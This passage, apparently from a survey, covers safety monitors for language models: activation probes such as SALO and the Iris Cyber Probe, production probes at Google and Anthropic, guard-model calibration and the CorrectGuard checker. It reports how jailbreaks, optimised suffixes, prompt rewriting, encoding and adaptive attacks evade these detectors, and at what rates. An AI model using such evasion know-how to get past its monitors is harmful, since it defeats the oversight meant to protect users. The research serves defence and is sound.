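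A harm signal alone does not show whether the model complied. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested a harm classifier on diffusion language models, which fill in a masked answer over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The classifier gave high scores to harmful requests whether the model complied or refused. Refusals of harmless requests had a median score of 0.008, but a tenth of them scored above 0.917, so the classifier also responds to refusal in some cases.

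Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build Latent Guard, a detector that checks whether a prompt's activation is closer to the harmful or the harmless group. On Qwen2, it detected 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3.

#### Why the alarm does not identify a cause

These monitors detect harm or a missing refusal, but not whether a particular intervention caused the outcome. Interventions can overlap, as an experiment by Arditi and colleagues shows. After they removed the refusal direction from the weights of Llama-2 7B, the model gave harmful answers to 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt but only 22.6% with its default one. With Qwen 7B, the system prompt made almost no difference.

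A monitor that detected a refusal by Llama could not determine whether the refusal came from the model's safety training, the system prompt or both. Separating the two causes would require paired runs.

### SALO and the tokens after a harmful word

Most refusal monitors read the last token of the prompt. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, argue that the signal is stronger earlier. They located it by copying activations from a harmful prompt into a harmless one:

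1. Write two prompts that differ in one word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?"
2. Run the bomb prompt and save its activations at every layer and token.
3. Run the cake prompt, but replace the activations at one token, across three neighbouring layers, with those saved from the bomb prompt.
4. Check whether the model now refuses to explain how to make a cake.
5. Repeat for every token and group of layers.

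If the model refuses, the copied activations were enough to cause a refusal. Copying activations from "How to make a" changes nothing, because the prompts are identical up to that point. The researchers had to read the full opening of each answer, because some copied activations made "I'm" likely but the model then continued with "happy" instead of "sorry".

The harmful word caused refusals from the early layers onwards. The next token, here the question mark, had little effect in the early layers but a strong effect in the middle layers. The effect then weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. In a larger test of 160 prompt pairs, copying activations at the token after the harmful word gave Llama-3.2-3B a peak refusal rate of over 60%, compared with about 30% for the last token.

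These experiments show which activations are sufficient to cause a refusal but not whether those activations are necessary, so a model might still refuse through a different mechanism if an attacker suppressed them.

#### Why a suffix cannot erase the signal

In the models tested, each activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so if an attacker adds text after "How to make a bomb?", the activations for those original tokens stay the same. The added text can change what the model does at the end of the prompt, but it cannot remove the signal near "bomb". This holds only for text added after the request, because an attack that puts text before the request or rewrites the request can change all the later activations.

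SALO, a detector by Hu and colleagues, reads activations for every prompt token across a band of middle layers, such as layers 5 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B. It slides small filters, each covering three layers and two, three or five tokens, over this grid of tokens and layers to detect patterns learned in training. For each pattern, it keeps only the strength of the best match anywhere in the prompt, then combines these values into a score.

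Taking the maximum over tokens matters because the signal occupies only a few of them. Averaging instead reduced detection of semantic jailbreaks on Llama from 100% to zero.

A suffix can change SALO's score even when the original activations stay fixed. The new tokens can produce stronger matches for some patterns, and the score falls if those patterns count as evidence of harmlessness.

#### How many attacks SALO flags

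Hu and colleagues trained SALO on about 5,500 ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, with known jailbreaks removed. They set its threshold to flag 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which consists mostly of safe requests that sound dangerous. The table shows the share of attacks that each model resisted without a defence, then the share that SALO flagged.

| Attack family | Qwen2.5-7B: resisted | Flagged | Mistral-7B: resisted | Flagged | Llama-3.1-8B: resisted | Flagged |
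|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 97.9% | 99.0% | 65.0% | 99.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% |
| Prefilling | 24.8% | 99.4% | 15.0% | 99.4% | 39.8% | 98.8% |
| Optimised suffix | 71.2% | 88.3% | 44.6% | 96.5% | 88.3% | 85.4% |
| Semantic jailbreak | 55.6% | 98.8% | 3.2% | 98.8% | 54.4% | 100.0% |

A flag here means that SALO detected a harmful prompt, even if the model would have refused it anyway. A deployer who wants to catch failed refusals would learn more from the share of successful attacks that SALO flagged, which the table does not give. That share must be at least 98.8% for semantic jailbreaks on Mistral, because nearly all of those attacks succeeded and SALO missed very few. Optimised suffixes succeeded against Llama only 11.7% of the time, and SALO missed 14.6% of all the suffix attacks, so in principle it could have missed every successful one.

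An ordinary linear probe performed nearly as well as SALO in several cases. It did slightly better than SALO on semantic jailbreaks against Qwen, flagging 99.2%, but it flagged only 32.0% of those against Mistral. A simpler method, which projects the last token's activation onto one fixed direction, did much worse. On Llama, it had an AUROC of 0.90 on XSTest but flagged only 13% of direct harmful requests and fewer than 1% of optimised suffixes.

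The 10% false positive rate would probably be lower on ordinary traffic, which contains fewer requests that sound dangerous. Hu and colleagues expect it to be negligible there but did not measure it. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) raises the wider concern that how such detectors behave may depend on the data used for their scores and thresholds as well as on the query.

#### Attackers who know about SALO

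In a test on Qwen, the attacker had full access to the model and the detector and optimised each suffix against both. SALO's detection rate fell from 98.6% to 84.3% on 70 prompts, but the share of attempts that produced harmful answers also fell, from 25.7% to 7.0%. Many of the suffixes that evaded SALO garbled the request so badly that the model answered a different question. In both versions of the attack, one harmful answer in 70 attempts escaped detection.

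That is a good result for SALO, but the test was limited. The attacker put a heavy weight on evading the detector and had only 50 optimisation steps. An attacker might do better by using more steps, improving the balance between the two goals, or rewriting the whole prompt.

SALO can also miss harm that the model's activations do not reflect. For example, Qwen complied with a prompt to review a product the writer had never used, and SALO scored that prompt only 0.06.

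Encoded requests pose a similar problem, because no refusal signal forms if the model doesn't decode the text while reading it. Hu and colleagues recommend decoding such inputs before they reach the model. A model that never decodes a request probably can't answer it either, so the more dangerous case is when the model decodes the request only while answering, after SALO has read the prompt.

### The Iris Cyber Probe

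An agent may work for hours, with harmless and harmful steps in the same conversation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built the Iris Cyber Probe for this setting. It monitors Beam, a large language model from their company, Reflection AI, and scores harm after every token in the user's requests and the model's work.

The probe reads one layer, compresses each activation from 5,120 numbers to 64, and uses these to update a memory of 128 numbers. In simplified form, the update for each number in the memory is:

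mₜ = (1 − gₜ) mₜ₋₁ + gₜ cₜ

Here mₜ₋₁ is the old value, cₜ is a new value computed from the current token, and gₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old value to replace. Suppose one number in the memory tracks harmful intent and stands at 0.9. An uninformative token with g = 0.1 and c = 0 lowers it only to 0.81, so the probe keeps most of the earlier signal. A token that clearly belongs to a refusal might have g = 0.8 and the same c, which would lower the value from 0.9 to 0.18. The computation per token stays the same however long the conversation gets.

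#### A label for each part of the conversation

If each conversation has only one label, a probe isn't trained to distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that follows it. Alfano and colleagues instead had a language-model judge divide each conversation into chunks, such as one request, action or explanation. The judge used a fixed set of policy questions to label each chunk as harmful or harmless, and left it unlabelled if the answer was unclear.

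With these labels, the score should rise at a harmful request, fall if the model refuses, and rise again if the model later helps. The probe therefore comes closer to detecting failed refusal than a probe that only recognises harmful requests would.

In a matched comparison, Alfano and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on chunk labels and on whole-conversation labels. They scored each with a version of AUROC limited to false positive rates below 10%, on which random guessing still scores 0.5. The probe trained on chunk labels was better at detecting harmful help from the model, scoring 0.863 against 0.614. Whole-conversation labels were slightly better for deciding whether a conversation contained any harm, at 0.958 against 0.947.

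#### What the probe catches

The researchers compared the probe with Kimi K3, a large language model that read each chunk's text and the context before it. They set both to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in separate validation data.

| | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks flagged | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Harmful conversations flagged at least once | 94.1% | 92.6% |
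| Harmless conversations flagged at least once | 5.4% | 5.9% |

The probe is mainly better at locating the harm, since the two monitors are almost equally good at spotting a harmful conversation. The extra false alarms on harmless chunks do not fully explain the difference, because the probe also scored higher on the limited AUROC (0.884 against 0.781).

The score does not always fall when it should. In conversations that contained some harm, the probe flagged 21% of the harmless chunks, compared with 0.8% in entirely harmless conversations. Among 2,828 harmful conversations, the first alarm came during the first harmful chunk in 1,586, earlier in 279 and later in 795. The other 168 had no alarm. If the alarm is late, an agent could already have run a damaging command.

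Some of these apparent errors may be labelling mistakes. When Alfano and colleagues inspected flagged chunks that the judge had called harmless, many seemed harmful. The same judging procedure labelled both the training and test data, so the 93.1% measures agreement with the judge. Training on the judge's labels also gives the probe an advantage over Kimi K3, which received only the policy as instructions.

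#### Replayed attacks and the cost of monitoring

An automated attacker called Shade made 15,507 attempts against Beam, of which 1,282 (8.27%) succeeded. Alfano and colleagues replayed the successful conversations with the probe on. It flagged 1,171 before the answer began and another 24 before it ended. If the software had blocked every flagged conversation, 87 attacks (0.56% of all attempts) would have succeeded.

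Shade had no chance to adapt to the probe, so a live attacker would probably succeed more often. The 87 attacks were also spread over 16 of the 88 harmful goals in the test, and an attacker needs only one method that works. The replay measures what the probe would add to Beam's existing protections, but it doesn't identify which of those protections had failed.

Monitoring reduced Beam's output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users when the probe had its own GPU. This required five GPUs instead of four, so output per GPU fell by about a fifth. When the probe shared one of the original four, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

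The probe raised false alarms in 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, some of them a million tokens long. Kimi K3 flagged only 0.03%, but it judged most of the sessions as a whole instead of after every token.

### The probes at Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic both designed probes for their commercial models, and both pair the probe with a language model as a second check. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's work, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's.

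| | Iris Cyber Probe | Gemini probe | Constitutional Classifiers++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse it detects | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Text it covers | Requests and answers | Prompts only | Requests and answers |
| Layers it reads | One | One | All |
| How it combines tokens | Recurrent memory | Highest weighted average over any 10 tokens | Moving average |
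| Training labels | Each chunk | Each prompt | Each exchange |
| Larger classifier | None | Gemini 2.5 Flash, for about 8% of prompts | A version of Claude Haiku 4.5, for about 5.5% of traffic |

The Gemini probe detects harmful requests by reading only the prompt, so it cannot show whether Gemini refused. A deployer would need to check the answer separately to find failed refusals.

#### Finding ten harmful tokens in a long prompt

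Kramár and colleagues wanted a probe that works on very long prompts without training it on such prompts, because doing so raised the training cost 22-fold. Averaging token scores over the whole text hides a short high-scoring passage. If ten neighbouring tokens score 5 and 900,000 others score −1, the average is almost −1. The probe they selected takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest, which is 5 in this example.

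A longer prompt also contains more runs of ten tokens, any of which might score high by accident. The risk is greater for probes that use only the highest-scoring token. One such probe caught every attack hidden in a long prompt but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

#### Learning from one label per exchange

Anthropic's probe must score an answer while the model writes it, but each training exchange has only one label. Suppose two conversations share a harmless opening, and only one turns harmful later. Ordinary training would push the score for the opening towards 50%, because half of its labels are "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the most weight in training to the tokens the probe already scores as most harmful. The probe can then give the shared opening a low score with almost no penalty. They also average scores over 16 tokens in training, so a single odd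 token doesn't trigger an alarm.

Reading the request and answer together helps catch attacks that split a request into pieces or disguise the answer, because each side could look harmless on its own. Human testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older system, which checked requests and answers separately, and 2 in 226,000 attempts against a classifier that read both together.

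#### When the larger classifier takes over

Google's system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and otherwise uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify it. This combination had lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty was large.

Anthropic's system sends every exchange above a threshold to the larger classifier, then combines the two raw scores:

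z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Combining the probe with an external classifier helps because their errors overlap less than those of two language-model classifiers. For example, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the external classifiers did. In a month-long trial on real traffic with blocking turned off, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests, or 500 per million. The larger classifier would check about 55,000 of every million requests.

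Neither arrangement can recover an attack to which the probe gives a confidently low score, because the larger classifier never receives it.

#### Errors on unfamiliar inputs

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes on several kinds of input that differed from the training data. The table compares a simple probe that averages over the whole prompt, an attention probe that learns which tokens to weight, the selected probe, and Flash alone.

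| Error | Simple average | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks missed over several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming attacks missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
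| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The new design nearly solved the problem of long prompts, but it hardly helped with the red-teaming attacks, in which a language model rewrote each request as part of a story. A deployer who tested only on known jailbreaks would expect to miss about 2% of attacks but might miss over 40%. Flash missed fewer of the rewritten attacks, but still a fifth of them.

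More varied training data helps. A version of the Iris probe trained only on synthetic conversations had a limited AUROC of 0.698 on real and vendor-supplied conversations. Replacing some of the synthetic data with real and vendor examples raised this to 0.836, with almost no loss on synthetic conversations.

The main evidence on how Constitutional Classifiers++ handles unfamiliar attacks comes from people who tried to break it. They made about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four. The drop is encouraging, but it is small enough that it could be chance.

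## Predicting when a safety classifier is wrong

When a guard model misses a harmful request, it outputs the label "safe", just as it does for the harmless requests that make up most traffic. The attacker will not report the miss, though a user may complain when a harmless request is blocked. A deployer who sees only the label cannot tell misses from correct passes, and also needs the probability that each verdict is right.

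### Harm scores and confidence in the verdict

Most guard models are language models that answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Software converts the probabilities of the two words into a harm score p between 0 and 1, and blocks the text if p reaches a threshold, often 0.5. The implied confidence in the label is p for "unsafe" and 1 − p for "safe". A harm score of 0.02 therefore implies 98% confidence that the text is safe.

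Whether such verdicts are right 98% of the time has to be measured. If only 85% of them are right, the probability that the verdict is correct is 0.85, and the score of 0.02 does not show this.

The expected calibration error (ECE) used earlier for stated confidence measures this gap over N verdicts, of which nₘ fall in confidence group m:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) |accₘ − confₘ|

Suppose a guard returns 1,000 verdicts. On 800 of them, its average confidence is 98% and its accuracy is 90%. On the other 200, its average confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 65%. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.074, or 7.4%. The more confident group contains 80 of the 150 wrong verdicts, so a deployer who rechecked only the other 200 would find fewer than half of the mistakes.

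### How well calibrated guard models are

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) was the first broad measurement, testing nine guards on 12 datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for answers (MD-Judge). For most of the guards plotted, the majority of confidence scores fell between 90% and 100%.

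Jailbreaks made calibration worse. On prompts from known attacks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. An F1 that high means at most about 13% of verdicts were wrong, so overconfidence cannot explain all of the calibration error. Much of it must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. Either way, the confidence was a poor guide for a deployer deciding which verdicts to trust.

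*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 more recent guards on seven datasets. The table shows seven of the guards. Log loss is the average of −log(probability given to the right label), so confident mistakes increase it sharply. A wrong verdict has a loss of 3.9 at 98% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%.

| Guard | Average ECE | Lowest and highest on one dataset | Log loss |
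|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% and 16.0% | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% and 26.6% | 0.47 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% and 23.8% | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.6% | 3.5% and 30.5% | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% and 27.1% | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% and 26.9% | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 3.3% and 65.4% | 0.63 |

LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' own model, hides some of the words in a text and measures whether they are easier to fill in if the text is assumed to be safe or unsafe. None of the seven datasets is devoted to jailbreaks, so the comparison doesn't show whether calibration under attack has improved since 2024.

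The range within each row matters more to a deployer than the average. Every guard in the table is well calibrated on at least one dataset and badly calibrated on another, and deployers rarely know which dataset their live traffic resembles.

Guards sometimes label a safe answer unsafe because the prompt was harmful. Lek and colleagues paired each safe answer with both a harmless and a harmful prompt, and asked each guard to judge the answer. With the harmful prompt, the share of safe answers labelled unsafe rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard, but by only 6 for LLaDA-Guard. A deployer who uses a guard with this bias to find failed refusals will get false alarms on harmful requests that the model refused properly.

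#### Recalibration

The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides the guard's logits by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. With T = 2, a confidence of 98% becomes 88%, and 90% becomes 75%.

How well this works depends on which data T is fitted to. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted T on half of a pool of test items. On the other half, ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 for six general-purpose models acting as moderators. Liu and colleagues tuned T on one dataset and applied it to others, which is closer to a deployer's situation. WildGuard's average ECE for prompts fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%.

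### Why good calibration can hide confident misses

If 1% of requests are harmful and a guard labels every request safe with 99% confidence, its verdicts are right 99% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore zero, but it misses every harmful request. ECE is an average over all verdicts, so the few harmful requests have little effect on it.

Real models come close to this. Hu tested moderators on about 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, half harmful and half harmless. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless ones. Its overall ECE of 36.8% hides the difference between 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, so anyone choosing a guard needs both figures.

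Log loss can also reveal confident mistakes that average ECE hides. NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have almost the same average ECE in the table above, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high, so it must be making some of its mistakes with near certainty.

To know which verdicts to recheck, a deployer needs confidence scores that rank them well, and temperature scaling cannot improve that ranking when there are only two labels. It raises or lowers all the confidences together and leaves their order unchanged, so a wrong verdict at 98% confidence still ranks above a correct one at 90%. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis by Rabanser (2025), shows more generally that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors.

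Some guards produce confidence scores that help predict which of their verdicts are wrong. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built a guard for text and images that returns a score in one pass. When it referred the least confident half of its cases onward, the error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. A competing guard that writes out its reasoning first gave scores of almost exactly 0 or 1 in 99.8% of cases, which leaves little basis for ranking its verdicts by confidence. Sampling it repeatedly would hardly help, because new reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text.

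### CorrectGuard

Many commercial guards return only a verdict, with no score at all, and privacy rules often forbid staff to read live traffic and label it. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, address this situation at Microsoft by training a second model to judge the guard's verdicts. It works as follows:

1. Run the guard on public datasets with known labels, and record each input, the guard's verdict and whether the verdict was right.
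2. Build a checker from these records. The strongest version is a prompt to GPT-5.4 containing ten examples, which asks for a single letter: A if the verdict is correct, B if not.
3. In use, give the checker each new input together with the guard's verdict.

The checker estimates P(y = ŷ | x, ŷ), the probability that the guard's verdict ŷ on input x matches the true label y. It does this without a person reading x and without access to the guard's internals.

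#### Testing on datasets the checker has never seen

A checker tested on the same sort of data it learned from would look better than it is. Faulkner and colleagues therefore used 13 datasets covering harmful requests, jailbreaks, instructions hidden in documents or emails, attempts to extract secrets, and harmless questions. For each dataset, they built the checker from the other 12 and tested it on that one. They then averaged the 13 results, weighting each equally.

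The three tested guards missed 46% to 59% of the inputs they should have flagged in this mixture and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the others. One likely reason is that several of the datasets contain hidden instructions, which a guard built to recognise harmful content may not cover. Similarly, Hu found that dedicated guards raised fewer false alarms than general models, but several missed more harm outside their documented categories.

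The natural baseline is to trust every verdict, which gives the same accuracy as the guard. The table shows the most accurate GPT-5.4 checker for each guard. Precision and recall are for detecting wrong verdicts.

| Guard | Harmful inputs missed | Guard's accuracy | Checker's accuracy | Gain in points | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 59% | 58% | 84% | 25.8 | 75% | 72% |
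| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 49% | 69% | 83% | 13.6 | 74% | 62% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 46% | 68% | 79% | 11.2 | 57% | 61% |

The headline gain of about 25 points came from the weakest guard. For Qwen3Guard, around four in ten flags were false, and the checker missed around four in ten wrong verdicts.

Checkers that need less compute added fewer points. Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the job, added 14.8 points on Granite Guardian, 8.2 on Qwen3Guard and 6.8 on GPT-OSS-Safeguard. A small neural network that reads only an embedding, a list of numbers summarising the text, added 14.4, 3.0 and 1.2 points on the same three classifiers.

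#### Is the checker judging the guard or the input?

When a classifier has only two labels, a checker that calls a verdict wrong is choosing the other label. If the software reversed every verdict the checker rejected, the resulting labels would be as accurate as the checker. The GPT-5.4 checkers are therefore classifiers themselves, with an accuracy of 79% to 84%.

GPT-5.4's accuracy as a checker hardly depends on the guard it checks, and is highest with the worst guard. This suggests that GPT-5.4 mostly classifies the input itself and makes little use of the guard's verdict. Its steady accuracy also explains why the gain is smaller for better guards, which leave fewer mistakes to correct. Faulkner and colleagues did not run GPT-5.4 alone on the same inputs, which would have shown how much the guard's verdict contributes.

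#### When mistakes are rare

The guards in this test were wrong on 31% to 42% of inputs, far more than one would expect on ordinary traffic. Suppose a checker flags 70% of wrong verdicts and 10% of right ones.

| | Guard wrong on 400 of 1,000 | Guard wrong on 20 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts flagged | 280 | 14 |
| Right verdicts flagged | 60 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 82% | 12.5% |
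| Mistakes left if the software reverses flagged verdicts | 180 | 104 |

Reversing the flagged verdicts cuts mistakes by more than half in the left column but multiplies them by five in the right column. There is a hint of this problem in the experiment, where the GPT-5.4 checkers brought no improvement for Granite Guardian on OpenOrca, the only dataset made up entirely of harmless inputs. A deployer should recheck flagged verdicts, and should not reverse them automatically without knowing how often the guard errs on the deployer's own traffic.

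### Risk-coverage curves

If a checker gives a probability instead of a yes or no, the deployer can accept the verdicts it rates most reliable and send the rest elsewhere. Coverage is the share of verdicts accepted, and risk is the error rate among them. Plotting risk against coverage, from the single most trusted verdict to all of them, gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all N cut-off points:

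AURC = (1/N) Σₖ R(k)

where R(k) is the error rate among the k most trusted verdicts. Take five verdicts which, from most to least trusted, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and their average is 0.20. With both wrong verdicts at the end it would be 0.13, the best possible here. A random order gives 0.40 on average, the plain error rate.

The interface Faulkner and colleagues used did not return probabilities for GPT-5.4, so their risk-coverage results cover only the cheaper checkers. The best of these reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.33–0.44, depending on the guard, to 0.17–0.22. They kept 37.5% to 52.0% of the guard's verdicts at an observed risk of 15%, and 23.8% to 36.1% at 10%.

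A deployer would need to check between 48% and 62.5% of verdicts again, and 15% of the accepted ones would still be wrong. On a million verdicts with 52% coverage, that is 480,000 further checks and 78,000 unchecked mistakes. By comparison, the systems at Google and Anthropic that pair activation probes with larger classifiers refer less than a tenth of traffic. Those systems work on much easier traffic, and CorrectGuard would presumably refer less there too, but nobody has measured how much.

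Choosing the right cut-off is also difficult. Faulkner and colleagues could locate the 15% point because they had the true labels. A deployer without labels may misjudge the risk by relying on the checker's probabilities, which were poorly calibrated on unfamiliar datasets, with an expected calibration error of at least 20.6%. Statistical guarantees can bound the risk, but they require labelled examples that resemble the live traffic.

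The AURC can also be misleading. For traffic that even machines aren't allowed to read, Faulkner and colleagues tried a checker that receives only the sign of each number in a text's embedding, with noise added. It cut the AURC by 18% to 35%, but at 10% risk it kept less than 2% of the verdicts of two of the guards, so it would be nearly useless to a deployer with that limit.

#### A simpler rule to beat

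The guards miss harmful inputs much more often than they flag harmless ones, so simply accepting every "unsafe" verdict and rechecking every "safe" one works well. Given 100 harmful and 100 harmless inputs, Qwen3Guard's error rates imply that it would flag 54 of the harmful ones and 7 of the harmless ones, so 89% of its 61 "unsafe" verdicts would be right. The rule would therefore give 30% coverage at about 11% risk without a checker. This is close to what the trained checkers achieve at 10% risk, though the comparison is rough because the 13 datasets have a different mix of harmful and harmless inputs.

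Faulkner and colleagues compare their checkers with an unranked baseline, which is much easier to beat than this rule. They also leave out the guards' own confidence scores, which a deployer running an open guard already has. Most of all, a deployer needs a curve for the "safe" verdicts alone, since those contain the misses.

### Errors shared by the guard and its checker

A checker is useful only where it disagrees with a mistaken guard. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often two models will be wrong together. If they wrongly accept an item with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept it is:

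p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose a guard passes 50 of 100 harmful requests and a second model, judging them separately, would pass 20. If their errors are independent, 10 requests get past both, so the second model exposes 40 of the guard's 50 misses. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, 16 get past both and the second model exposes 34. At worst, all 20 requests that get past the second model also get past the guard, and the second model exposes 30.

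Gorbett and colleagues measured how well disagreement between models exposes errors, using 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether general claims were true or false, not whether content was safe, and the researchers read these judgements from probes on the models' activations. Disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

Taking the checker from a different developer than the guard had little effect on the share of false claims that both models accepted. With one kind of probe, this share fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, although the correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26. With another kind of probe, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The checker's accuracy matters more than who developed it. Using a different developer has no downside and may help a little, but a deployer should not accept a less accurate checker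 to get one.

The figures for guards could be worse. Gorbett and colleagues' models judged each claim independently, whereas CorrectGuard shows the checker the guard's verdict, which might sway it towards agreement. An attacker can also look for inputs that fool both models, and the test on true-or-false claims had no attacker.

Shared errors are hard to find without labels, but some can be detected from contradictions. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If two models accept both claims, they share at least one mistake. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that pairs of models jointly accepted were false, but this test could prove errors in only 2% to 11%. The test cannot detect a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A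 detector trained on labelled examples of shared errors had an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets and about 0.65 on new ones.

### Whether the checker should replace the guard

Even if GPT-5.4 is right about 80% of the time and the guard 60% to 70%, running both may be worthwhile, depending on the cost and the kind of harm.

Suppose a call to the strong model costs 1, the checker costs c per verdict, and the checker allows the deployer to accept a share r of verdicts. Checking every verdict and referring those not accepted to the strong model costs c + (1 − r) per request, which is cheaper than using the strong model for everything only if c is less than r. With r between 0.375 and 0.52, a small network on an embedding easily meets this condition, but GPT-5.4 does not, because its c is about 1. A deployer willing to pay for GPT-5.4 on every request should first try it as the guard.

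*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems, including dedicated guards and general models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted to act as guards. Neither kind was best on every task. The best of each kind detected 93% to 96% of plainly harmful requests and answers, and the dedicated guards were typically about five times faster. General models had higher median detection on three of four jailbreak datasets, with fewer false alarms, but the closed frontier models cost ten to a hundred times as much. Two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection. Within a family of models, more capable versions did not reliably detect more.

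Replacement therefore makes most sense against jailbreaks, where speed and price allow it. Elsewhere, a fast guard that refers selected inputs to another model is the better design, provided that the second model can correct the guard's mistakes. CorrectGuard's checkers learn where the guard is wrong, whether or not the next model would do better. *SafeRoute* (2025) has a more useful target, because it trains its router to find inputs that a small guard gets wrong and a larger one gets right. With perfect routing of this kind, Llama Guard 3's 1-billion and 8-billion versions together beat either one alone while rarely calling the larger. Inputs that both guards get wrong stay with the small one, since calling the larger one would not correct the error.

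## Turning a score into an alarm

To act on a monitor's score, the software needs a threshold and a response for queries whose scores cross it. Choosing the threshold is hard because failures are rare, so even a monitor that did well in testing can produce mostly false alarms in use.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Suppose a system answers 1,000,000 queries and the intervention fails on 1,000 of them. A monitor with 93% recall and a 5% false positive rate catches 930 of the failures. It also flags 5% of the other 999,000 queries, which adds 49,950 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real.

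The usual remedy is a second check on the flagged queries. If this check has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it keeps 837 of the 930 caught failures and about 500 of the false alarms. About 63% of the remaining alarms are real, but the two checks together miss 163 failures, compared with 70 for the first monitor alone.

Independence is a strong assumption, because the only harmless queries that reach the second monitor are those the first one wrongly flagged. Many of these will be difficult cases, such as innocent questions that sound dangerous. If the two monitors' false alarms have a correlation of 0.3, the earlier formula for shared errors gives about 7,000 false alarms instead of 500. Even if the monitors still caught the same 837 failures, only 11% of alarms would be real.

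Language models tend to share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or base architecture. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which combining models improved reliability less than half as much as it would if their errors were independent. According to research cited in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), models that share more errors are worse at overseeing one another. A deployer should therefore measure the second check's error rates on queries the first one flagged, rather than multiply rates from separate tests.

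### Raising an alarm while the model writes

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec et al., 2026) studies a simple monitor that can interrupt an unfinished answer. At each step t, a separate model called a verifier reads the text so far and returns a score sₜ, its estimate of the probability that the output is safe. A step can be a token, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. With λ = 0.5 and scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.85, the alarm goes off at the third step.

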